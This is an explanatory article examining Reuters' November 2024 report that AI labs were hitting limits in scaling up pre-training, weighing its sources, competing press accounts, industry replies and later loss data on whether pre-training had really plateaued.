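# Reuters' November 2024 report that AI labs were reaching the limits of scaling up pre-training

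## What the report said and who its sources were

On 11 November 2024, the news agency Reuters published *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (2024), by Krystal Hu and Anna Tong. They reported that companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had met "unexpected delays and challenges" in building ever larger language models, which had been the usual way to make AI smarter. In response, the companies were developing techniques that let a model work for longer on a question before answering it. The best-known scientist in the story was Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, who told Reuters that results from scaling up "pre-training" had plateaued.

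### How companies make a language model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. In pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, the model predicts each next token in a huge body of text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal about language but does not yet follow instructions or behave like an assistant. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on the models it released in July 2024, describes one such model.

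Post-training is all the training that developers do on a base model after pre-training. It includes reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well, such as correct answers to mathematics problems. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers, and test-time compute is the computing power used at that stage to get a better answer. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely available "reasoning model", which writes out a long chain of steps before it answers.

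In 2024, companies had practical reasons to expect that more data and computing power would keep improving their models. OpenAI had pre-trained each generation of its GPT models on a larger scale than the last, and each was clearly better. Researchers had also fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that linked the size of a training run to how well the model predicted text. Meta relied heavily on this pattern. Its team pre-trained the largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens, compared with 1.8 trillion for Llama 2, and used almost 50 times as much computation as for the largest Llama 2 model. The team changed the model's design very little and credited the gains mainly to better data and greater scale. Hu and Tong pointed out that technology companies had publicly said scaling would keep working, and that the AI boom had greatly raised those companies' valuations.

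### The claims and the people behind them

The article mixes on-the-record interviews, anonymous sources, remarks from conference stages and statements with no source at all.

| Claim | Whose word it rests on |
|---|---|
| The techniques behind o1 could reshape competition in AI and change which resources companies need | "A dozen AI scientists, researchers and investors" |
| Results from scaling up pre-training have plateaued | Sutskever, in the reporters' paraphrase |
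| Major labs have met delays and disappointing outcomes in the race to beat GPT-4 | Three unnamed people "familiar with private matters" |
| Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind are working on their own versions of the technique | Five unnamed people familiar with the efforts |
| Twenty seconds of thinking helped a poker program as much as an enormous increase in scale | Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, at a conference in October |
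| OpenAI can make its models better very quickly and means to stay ahead | Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, at a conference in October |
| Computing will move from training clusters to "inference clouds" | Sonya Huang, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, to Reuters |
| A "second scaling law" at inference has raised demand for chips | Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, at a conference in October |
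| Easily accessible data has run out, power shortages have hindered training, and large runs are prone to hardware failure | No stated source |

Hu and Tong cited the dozen people as believing that the new techniques could change the industry, not as saying that progress had slowed. The evidence that pre-training had produced disappointing results comes from Sutskever and the three unnamed people. Hu and Tong also wrote that "some of the most prominent AI scientists" were now speaking out about the limits of scaling, but named only Sutskever.

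It is hard to know how much evidence the three unnamed sources provide. "Familiar with private matters" could describe an employee, an investor or a former colleague, and the article does not tie any of them to a particular lab or model. Under Reuters' handbook, *Standards & Values*, reporters may use unnamed sources for information that nobody will give on the record, should weigh such a source's position and motive, and must not write "sources" when they have only one. So there were presumably three real people, but their accounts may not be independent. The weekend before, the technology publication The Information had reported disappointment inside OpenAI over a model internally called Orion. If all three had Orion in mind, they were describing a single training run.

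OpenAI declined to comment, Google and xAI did not respond, and Anthropic had no immediate comment. When Reuters asked Nvidia how the change might affect demand for its products, the company referred Reuters to its recent presentations.

Of the five named speakers, Hu and Tong presented only Sutskever and Sonya Huang as having talked to Reuters. Sonya Huang and a colleague, Pat Grady, had already used almost the same sentence as her remark, about a move "from a world of massive pre-training clusters toward inference clouds", in *Generative AI's Act o1*, a Sequoia Capital essay from that autumn. The other three speakers worked for companies that stood to gain from the new technique. Brown and Weil worked for OpenAI, which had just put o1 on sale, and Jensen Huang worked for Nvidia, which supplies the chips.

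### Sutskever's words and the reporters' words

Sutskever studied under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and was an early advocate of scaling. He also founded the OpenAI team whose work led to the company's reasoning models, according to Reuters' February 2025 story *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion*. He left OpenAI in May 2024. A month later, he started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy (Fortune, 2025). By September, SSI had raised $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation from investors including the venture firms Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz. The November article names both firms as backers of OpenAI and xAI but doesn't mention their stake in SSI.

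That gave Sutskever a commercial reason to play down the value of scaling. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out the next day in The Obsolete Newsletter that SSI had far less money than its competitors, so it benefited from the idea that money was buying less progress. But this motive does not fully explain his comments, because he had said something similar when he had the opposite incentive. In April 2023, while still chief scientist of the company that had gained most from scaling, he said in Stanford eCorner's *The Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-3 had come from scaling and that "things will change a little bit". In September 2024 he complained to Reuters that people who invoke the scaling hypothesis forget to ask "what are we scaling?", and predicted that the existing formula would change. Hu and Tong were two of the three reporters on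 that interview.

In the November article, Sutskever called the 2010s "the age of scaling", said that the field was back in an age of "wonder and discovery", and added that "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." He declined to describe SSI's work beyond saying that it had an alternative approach to scaling up pre-training. The phrase "have plateaued" is Reuters' paraphrase. Sutskever's quoted words are compatible with a plateau, but also with the view that pre-training still gave steady gains and something else now gave larger ones. His chronology is loose, since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, both after the 2010s.

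Reuters paraphrased Sutskever's remark about a plateau. It tells its journalists that quotations are "sacrosanct" and recommends reported speech where a speaker's phrasing is awkward. It does not let sources vet stories before publication. We can reasonably infer that Sutskever said something which two reporters, both of whom had interviewed him before, understood as a plateau, but he may not have used that word and might not have accepted it.

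The paraphrase also does not specify what had stopped rising. It could be how accurately base models predict text, their test scores, or the improvement customers notice, and these do not necessarily rise together. Hu and Tong also did not write whose results Sutskever meant, and he had left OpenAI about six months earlier.

Readers argued over this under Lovely's post on LessWrong, a forum with many members who work on AI safety. One wrote that Reuters had misinterpreted Sutskever, who had only meant that other directions now worked better, and cited another member's comment in support. That member replied that this went too far. The paraphrase might be justified if Sutskever had told the reporters more than the article quotes. Otherwise, a plateau did not follow from his words, though it could still be true. The same member noted that Sutskever had left OpenAI before it trained its first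 model on a cluster of 100,000 chips, and that one disappointing run would be weak evidence anyway. Another reply argued that when a credible outlet writes that a person told it something, it is attributing the claim to that person, with or without a direct quotation, and that even a few minutes of conversation contain far more than gets printed. One of the doubters then retracted a comment. The reply is right about attribution, but it doesn't show what else Sutskever said, so it remained unclear what exactly he thought had flattened.

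Outlets ran the story under different headlines. On 11 November the Indian site Republic World published Reuters' *OpenAI and others seek new path to smarter AI* (2024) with a headline ending "as current methods hit limitations", and the discussion site Slashdot used the same wording. The methods hit "hurdles" in MacDailyNews' *OpenAI and others seek new path to smarter AI* and "snags" in the copy on China Daily's Hong Kong site, Reuters' *OpenAI, others seek new path to smarter AI* (2024). Hurdles and snags are problems that can be overcome, while a limitation may be permanent. Reuters refiled the story on 14 November with a note that it had fixed the formatting and changed no content, and the two full texts agree in their claims, figures and quotations.

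### The technical details

The refiled report still gives a wrong figure for the number of chips in a big training run. Hu and Tong wrote that such a run costs tens of millions of dollars and uses "hundreds of chips" at once. Four months earlier, Meta's Llama Team had described pre-training its largest model on up to 16,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI training. "Hundreds" fits an older generation of models. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey of the field, gives 992 GPUs for OPT-175B, an earlier Meta model, and tens of thousands for the large runs of its time.

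The article's GPU count cannot be right. Meta's run took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and each GPU performed about 400 trillion per second, so the run needed about 26 million GPU-hours. That is 67 days of continuous work for 16,384 GPUs, but about six years for 500. The article's cost figure is more plausible, since at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost roughly $53 million.

The claim about hardware failure is better supported. Over 54 days of pre-training, Meta's team logged 466 interruptions. Of these, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected, or about one unexpected interruption every three hours. The team attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, most often in the GPUs. Interruptions are so common because the job runs on many chips working in step, and one failure can halt all of them. The survey gives an example from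 Alibaba, where a single machine had a 1.5% chance of failing on a given day. With eight GPUs per machine, a system of 1,000 GPUs has 125 machines, and the chance that at least one fails that day is 1 − 0.985¹²⁵, or about 85%.

Frequent failures did little harm to Meta's training run. Its software saved the state of the model at intervals and restarted the job from the last saved copy. The run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, and staff had to make a significant manual intervention only three times. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, cites a figure of 97% for a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Breakdowns can make a run late and expensive, but they are a poor explanation for a model that finishes training and then disappoints, since a restarted run continues from the last saved copy. However, a chip that returns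 wrong numbers without stopping could damage the model itself, and Meta's team traced six of its 419 unexpected interruptions to such silent corruption. All these figures come from runs that succeeded, and a lab with a failed run has less reason to publish its log.

Hu and Tong also wrote that researchers may not know how well a model performs until the end of a run that can last months. This is too strong as a general statement. Before training its largest model, Meta's team trained a series of small ones, measured how the probability they gave to correct test answers rose with computation, and converted that probability into an expected score. On a test of science questions called ARC Challenge, the forecast was only slightly below the final result. The team called such forecasts difficult because formulas fitted to small runs can be noisy, so surprises remained possible. Meta's paper also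 describes an electricity problem different from the shortages in the article. When thousands of GPUs pause or start together, a data centre's demand can change by tens of megawatts at once, which strains the grid.

Hu and Tong also described labs as struggling to release a model that outperforms GPT-4, which was inaccurate if taken literally, because several already had. In the comparison that Meta's team published in July, a January 2024 version of GPT-4 scored 41.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Llama 3 scored 51.1%, OpenAI's own GPT-4o 53.6% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 59.4%. The three unnamed sources probably had in mind a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and by that standard a model could beat GPT-4 on most tests and still be a disappointment.

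## The November 2024 dispute over a scaling wall

Hu and Tong's article was the second of three reports published within five days. On Saturday 9 November, Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati of The Information wrote that improvement in OpenAI's GPT models appeared to be slowing. Reuters followed on Monday, and Bloomberg on Wednesday 13 November. Readers soon treated the three reports as a single story that AI had hit a "wall".

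### Three reports in five days

The Information's reporters brought Orion to public attention. In passages that Lovely quoted in The Obsolete Newsletter, OpenAI employees who had used or tested the model found it better than its predecessors, but the gain was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. One employee said that Orion was better at language tasks but might not beat earlier models at coding. The reporters suggested that a shortage of good training text was a cause. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, OpenAI had set up a "Foundations Team" to deal with the shortage and had trained Orion partly on text written by GPT-4 and o1. An employee worried that training on this text would make Orion resemble the older models.

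Reuters reported much less about any particular model. It contributed on-the-record comments about pre-training in general from Sutskever, a famous scientist.

Rachel Metz, Shirin Ghaffary, Dina Bass and Julia Love of Bloomberg extended the story to three companies in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI* (2024), which NDTV republished. Two people told them that Orion had missed OpenAI's targets and that in late summer it did poorly on coding questions it had not been trained on, partly for lack of coding data. Three people said that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations. Two more described problems with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model of its generation. One of them said that it scored better than the older Opus, but by less than it should have, given its size and cost.

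Some of these sources could be the same people. The Information did not say how many OpenAI employees it cited, and they may include Bloomberg's two. Reuters' three unnamed sources could overlap with either group. The accounts do differ a little, though. The Information's sources compared Orion's gain with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while Bloomberg's were harsher, comparing it with the smaller step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Overlap is also less likely across companies, since few people would know the internal test results of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Other reports also described trouble at Google. The Information's first article mentioned similar challenges there, and Victor wrote in the same publication's *Following OpenAI, Google Changes Tack to Overcome AI Slowdown* that Gemini was no longer improving at the previous year's rate. According to The Decoder, The Verge had reported that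 Gemini 2.0 was missing internal targets. The account of Claude 3.5 Opus had the thinnest support. Apart from rumours, it came from two people who spoke to Bloomberg. Fortune's *What caused OpenAI's $19.6 billion pivot* (2025) later strengthened the case on Orion, citing two former employees who said OpenAI had originally intended the model to be GPT-5.

The idea of a plateau also predated the three reports. The Decoder article *Google's rumored Gemini 2.0 launch in December could support LLM stagnation thesis* had already linked it to a rumour that Anthropic had shelved Opus.

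The claims became stronger as others repeated them. On 9 November, TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024) said that, according to The Information, Orion might not be reliably better "in some areas, such as coding". By 26 November, Sparks (2024) had omitted that qualification in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, a note on Georgetown University's law site, which said that Orion was not reliably better than GPT-4 and that an era of explosive growth might be ending. Efrati, one of the three reporters on the original story, had been much calmer. He wrote on X, "The sky isn't falling," and predicted that language models would be combined with reasoning models.

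### The sceptics' claim to vindication

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, responded within minutes of seeing Efrati's post about the first report. In *CONFIRMED*, he wrote that scaling was running out, as he had warned in his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". That essay had made him a target, and in a 2025 article for Fortune he recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had responded to it with "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic".

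How far the reports vindicated him depends on the claim. He was early on timing. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPTs Are Maxed Out* quotes his 2022 essay as suggesting that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, and it was such a large improvement that Orion fell short by comparison in 2024. He had also argued that scale alone would not cure hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) or give models a grasp of abstraction. The November reports contain no evidence for or against either of these claims.

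Marcus's claim that scaling laws describe what has happened so far and need not continue to hold was better supported. His opponents' replies show that they agreed with him on this. But he also wrote that the "financial bubble may burst quickly" once people understood the limits, and no such collapse came in the following two years. He too had something to gain, since he had a reputation to restore and a recent book, *Taming Silicon Valley*, to sell.

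Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was milder, telling Bloomberg that "the AGI bubble is bursting a little bit". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people at many intellectual tasks. She thought "different training approaches" might be needed. The labs were already trying them, and o1 was the product of one. Hugging Face hosts openly shared models, many of which compete with the big labs' products.

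### Replies from the industry

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the most careful of the industry's statements, although it was not really a reply. His interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Dario Amodei* (2024), came out on 11 November, two days before Bloomberg's story, and Anthropic referred Bloomberg's reporters to it instead of commenting. In it he said that scaling laws are "not laws of the universe. They're empirical regularities", and that he would bet on their continuing but was not certain. He said a shortage of data was one of the things that could derail progress. He had a strong interest in the bet, because he expected the cost of training a leading model to rise from $100 million in 2024 to $100 billion in the following years, and investors would be unlikely to pay for that if they thought scaling was over.

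Altman replied on X on Thursday 14 November, "There is no wall," according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman says 'there is no wall'* (2024). OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion the month before. He did not specify in the post whether he meant pre-training or AI progress as a whole, and if he meant the latter, Sutskever could have agreed with him. Altman had helped set the standard that Orion missed. In March 2024, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, he predicted on a podcast that the next model would improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

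His colleague Will Depue joked that scaling had indeed hit a wall, "and that wall is 100% evaluation saturation". *AI #90* (Mowshowitz, 2024) reproduced the exchange. Depue meant that models were scoring so close to the maximum on many tests that the tests could no longer measure improvement. One argument for a plateau was The Decoder's observation that rival models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had converged since 2023. Depue's point answers this well, because scores will converge on any test that all the models have nearly mastered. But it doesn't answer Bloomberg's sources, who described a model that got coding questions wrong.

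On Nvidia's earnings call on 20 November, Jensen Huang said that pre-training scaling "is intact and it's continuing" and called it "an empirical law, not a fundamental physical law", according to Computer Weekly. He added that it was "not enough", and that companies had found two further ways to scale, in post-training and at inference. Nvidia sells the chips for all three, so it would do well whichever one labs expanded. Its quarterly revenue had just risen 94% to $35.08 billion, according to *Nvidia beats earnings expectations as investors eye demand for Blackwell AI chips* (Parvini, 2024).

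Marcus, Amodei and Huang agreed that scaling laws are observed patterns that could stop holding. They disagreed about whether that was happening in 2024, and none of them published measurements that could settle the question.

### What happened to Claude 3.5 Opus

On 11 December, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis contradicted Bloomberg's account of Anthropic's missing model. In *Scaling Laws*, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) wrote that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and that it "performed well", with the improvement expected from its size. According to them, Anthropic kept the model for internal use because that made more money. Anthropic used Opus to write training examples for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help grade its answers. This produced a much better Sonnet that cost about the same to run, so there was little reason to sell the more expensive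 model. Patel and colleagues dismissed reports of failure as "FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt), but cited no source for their own version. SemiAnalysis sells research on chips and data centres, and its business benefits when companies keep building them.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile than that language suggests. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* pointed out that everyone agreed Anthropic had trained Opus and then not released it. Cost was a consideration, since Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the previous Opus and $15 for Sonnet. But OpenAI had just begun selling a $200-a-month subscription for the strongest version of o1, which suggested that some customers would have paid a high price for Opus if it had been dramatically better. The newsletter concluded that Opus was probably both useful for training Sonnet and somewhat disappointing.

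In January 2025, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Anthropic had not used any larger or more expensive model in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, contrary to rumours. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* interpreted this as a denial that Opus had produced training data for Sonnet. If that reading is correct, it rules out the reason Patel and colleagues gave for holding Opus back and makes Bloomberg's explanation more likely.

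However, Amodei may have been talking only about the Sonnet released in June, while SemiAnalysis had written about the improved version of October. He put Sonnet's training nine to twelve months before his essay, in roughly the first four months of 2024, which fits the June release. He also wrote that AI companies use spare chips to train larger models, some of which "needed more than one try to get right". He did not name Opus, but the description fits what Bloomberg's sources said.

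The most telling evidence came from Jack Clark, another Anthropic executive and a co-founder of the company. Willison (2024), a blogger and independent AI researcher, posted Clark's comment on 23 December. Clark called the talk of a wall true "in a very narrow sense", because larger models were gaining less on difficult benchmarks than their predecessors had. He thought it false in a larger sense, because using more computing power to answer questions was now producing rapid gains. Clark had strong reason to deny that larger models were gaining less and was in a position to know about Opus, so his concession deserves more weight than Altman's denial.

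### What a plateau would and would not mean

Lovely had drawn a similar distinction on 12 November. He was inclined to believe in a plateau, having predicted in June that the next generation of models would be a smaller step than GPT-4 had been. But he argued that the evidence pointed to diminishing returns from scaling up pre-training, a much narrower claim than that deep learning as a whole had hit a wall. He expected AI to keep improving, though more slowly than in the previous dozen years. He warned that the people with the best information all had large financial interests in what the public believed.

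Patel and colleagues tried to get around that problem by looking at companies' spending. Amazon was preparing 400,000 chips for Anthropic at an estimated cost of $6.5 billion, and Meta was planning a two-gigawatt data centre. Patel and colleagues took this as a sign that decision-makers still believed in scaling. But Lovely had already explained why heavy spending is also compatible with a plateau in pre-training. Labs were short of computing power anyway, and they would need even more data centres if progress now depended on both very large base models and much more computation at inference.

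Much larger training runs were also still to come. Patel and colleagues estimated that another tenfold increase in training computation would need more chips than a single data-centre site could hold, so labs would have to spread the run across several sites. Nobody in November 2024 could know what such a run would produce, which limits what we can infer from Orion about larger models. But this uncertainty does not explain why Orion fell short of OpenAI's expectations.

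In *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, assumed for the sake of argument that pre-training had plateaued and considered what would follow. It described pre-training as one of several stages. Post-training was already making models better at software engineering, and models like o1 improved when they had longer to work on a question. Longer answers could also help with training, because a model that reaches more correct solutions produces more good examples to learn from. The think tank compared the situation to the car industry about fifteen years earlier, when gains from improving combustion engines had slowed just as hybrid and electric cars were arriving.

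It still saw risks in a plateau: progress would become harder to predict, and companies might diverge further as each guarded its own methods. The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, so it could miss a model whose abilities come largely from computation at inference.

### Sutskever's position after the article

Sutskever returned to the subject a month after the Reuters article, at the NeurIPS conference in Vancouver, where he was accepting an award for a 2014 paper. Dastin (2024) reported the talk for Reuters in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," Sutskever said, this time explaining that computing power was growing but data was not, "because we have but one internet". In 2023, as OpenAI's chief scientist, he had called the data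 situation "still quite good".

The talk supports the general direction of Reuters' paraphrase, but not the claim that results had already plateaued. In November, Hu and Tong reported Sutskever as saying that results "have plateaued", while in December he predicted an end without giving a date. His argument about data also implies a different kind of limit, because a lab that runs out of new text can no longer scale up in the usual way, even if more text would still have helped.

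In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025, give or take a few years, with an age of research before it and another starting in 2026. In the Reuters article, he had assigned scaling to the 2010s and described the age of discovery as already under way. The later dates fit the history of the GPT models much better, and they put the Reuters interview within the age of scaling.

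He also told Patel that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do. This fits the milder reading of his 2024 quotations, that scaling still helped but was no longer the best route to large advances. It is hard to reconcile with a plateau in the strict sense, where further scaling brings nothing. On its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), six days before the interview came out, Nvidia listed his own company, Safe Superintelligence, among the model builders that were "all scaling compute aggressively".

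## Whether pre-training had plateaued

Test scores and customers' impressions are indirect measures of pre-training because they also depend on what a lab does to the base model afterwards. A more direct measure is loss, also called log-perplexity, which shows how well a base model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". You give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. The loss is the average over all the tokens in a test text, and lower is better. A loss of 1 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.8 means about 45%.

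### What a scaling law predicts

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their losses. Researchers call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model that the team then built:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set how large these two terms are, while the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The team estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

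The table starts from Chinchilla's own size and multiplies both parameters and tokens by ten, twice.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Penalty for model size | Penalty for data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so each row requires a hundred times as much as the one above it. The middle row would take about one and a half times the computation of Meta's largest Llama 3 run, and the bottom row about 150 times. The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.12 and the next by only 0.06. The formula therefore predicts diminishing returns even when scaling works normally. A smaller improvement than last time, even from a lab that spent far more on the model, would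 show that the scaling law had broken only if the loss was also higher than the formula had forecast.

In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI disputed the constants. They reconstructed some of DeepMind's data from a published chart and found that the original estimates fitted it poorly. Their version has a higher floor, about 1.82, and gives losses of 1.97, 1.89 and 1.85 for the three rows. The returns still diminish, but less improvement remains. Both versions are extrapolations here, since the largest of DeepMind's 400 models had about 16 billion parameters.

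### Four meanings of "plateaued"

Hu and Tong's word could describe at least four situations, and different evidence would reveal each of them.

| What "plateaued" could mean | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| More computation no longer lowers the loss | Similar models trained with more and more computation, whose losses stay flat where the scaling law predicts a fall |
| The loss falls as predicted, but users notice little | Falling losses alongside small gains in test scores or weak demand |
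| Large runs fail, or labs do not attempt them | Training logs, or figures showing that the computation behind new base models did not rise |
| Labs run out of text or money | Runs that labs cut back or cancelled for lack of new text or funds |

Scaling would have stopped working only if loss had stopped falling as computation grew. None of the November 2024 articles gave any figures for loss, so readers could not tell whether the disappointing models had done worse than the scaling law predicted or only worse than their makers expected.

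### OpenAI's figures

Leading labs rarely publish their models' losses. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. He wanted developers to adopt loss as a common measure for safety limits, and wrote that this mattered more than the advantage competitors would get from seeing where OpenAI stood.

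The chart covers 13 base models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 has a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the latest models are below 0.8. This means the typical probability assigned to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. These losses can be far below the Chinchilla floor of 1.69 because the floor depends on the kind of text and how a program divides it into tokens, and code is much more repetitive than ordinary writing.

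METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, analysed the figures two days later. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The exact multiple is uncertain because the steeper part of the line covers less than a year. METR put it at between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written article on Techkoll, a Swedish news site that has an editor review its output.

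A decline of 0.022 a year from GPT-3.5's release in late 2022 to February 2026 comes to about 0.07. That is slightly less than the drop between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which took only a few months, so almost all the improvement of those years came at the start. Zvi Mowshowitz made the same observation from the individual points in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). He saw little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models, with the exception of GPT-4.5, which was larger. By his account, pre-training began improving again with GPT-5.3, and the leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was "huge".

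Hu and Tong's article came out in the middle of this flat period. In November 2024, someone who had seen the losses of OpenAI's models could reasonably have said they had plateaued since GPT-4.

Raschka drew the opposite conclusion from the same chart, arguing that pre-training had never plateaued and had only become "boring" as attention moved to reinforcement learning. The 2026 figures and GPT-4.5 support him. But the long flat stretch is hard to reconcile with his view unless OpenAI was not scaling up its base models during that time. Raschka acknowledged that an important piece was missing, and wrote that he would love to see the chart with training computation on the horizontal axis instead of dates.

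### Why dates are not enough

The scaling law relates loss to parameters and tokens, not to time, so a chart of loss over time can be flat for two different reasons. The lab may have used much more computation without reducing loss, which would be a plateau in the strict sense. Or it may have used about the same amount of computation for each new base model, in which case the law predicts a flat line. A company can also use better training methods to make a model smaller and cheaper at the same loss, which would benefit its customers but would not appear as progress on the chart.

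Readers could also make the opposite mistake with a steep fall over a few months, which could come from better algorithms or from a lab suddenly using computing power that it had not put into pre-training before. OpenAI's chart does not show the computation used for each model, so readers cannot tell which explanation is right.

GPT-4.5, which the 2024 reports called Orion, is the best evidence on this point because it was the only much larger model of the flat period. Its loss was clearly lower than that of the models around it and, according to Don't Worry About the Vase, about the same as that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026. This counts strongly against the idea that extra computation had stopped helping by late 2024. It does not show that the loss fell as much as it should have, because OpenAI has not published the model's size or the computation it used.

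OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. In the company's own comparison, the model improved substantially on GPT-4o, scoring 71.4% against 53.6% on the GPQA science questions and 36.7% against 9.3% on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released a month earlier, scored 79.7% and 87.3% on the same tests. GPT-4.5 also cost developers $75 per million input tokens, 30 times as much as GPT-4o, and OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service that July. The disappointment that journalists heard about in 2024 was real, but it had more to do with the model's price and the alternatives than with any failure of extra computation to improve results.

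After GPT-4.5, OpenAI went back to selling models built on base models with losses close to GPT-4's, presumably because they were cheaper to run and reasoning made up the difference. If so, part of the flat line reflects OpenAI's choice of which models to sell.

### Two years of trouble at OpenAI

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offered a more specific explanation for both the flat line and the bend, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then fixed the problem. In the meantime OpenAI had accumulated far more computing power than its base models were using, so after the fix it could scale up several times in quick succession. The bend falls around March 2026, when OpenAI had a new model internally named "Spud", which its president, Greg Brockman, had described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimated that five or six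 months separated Spud from GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs last three to four months, so there was enough time for a few overlapping ones.

This account combines a failure to scale with a batch of better algorithms, which people might otherwise treat as rival explanations. gw called it the "null hypothesis to beat", without claiming it was certainly right, and criticised METR for leaving it out. Its weakest part is the evidence for the two years of failure, which gw called common knowledge, with a link to SemiAnalysis. Brockman also had an interest in making a new model sound like a breakthrough. Still, the explanation fits the press accounts of 2024, the position of GPT-4.5 and the timing of the bend, and it requires no change in how scaling works. It also implies that some of the fast progress in 2026 was catching up, which OpenAI could not repeat once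 it had used its spare computing power. The internal model that METR excluded does not yet show such a slowdown, as its loss is even lower than that of GPT-6.2.

If gw is right, the Reuters article correctly described runs that had gone wrong at OpenAI, but the plateau was in the company's execution.

### Whether the curve is an artefact

The shape of the chart might also come partly from how OpenAI measured loss. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord objected soon after publication that OpenAI had tested its models only on code, while labs have increasingly emphasized code in training. A newer model could then look much better on this chart without having improved as much at predicting other text.

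In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested a version of this objection on 19 reasoning models with public base models. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and had between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov calculated each base model's loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and Ivanov concluded that the choice of code made little difference. This weakens Ord's objection but does not refute it. Losses on individual datasets correlated less strongly than losses on the mixtures, and OpenAI used a single source, its own code. OpenAI may also have changed its training mix more than the makers of the public models did.

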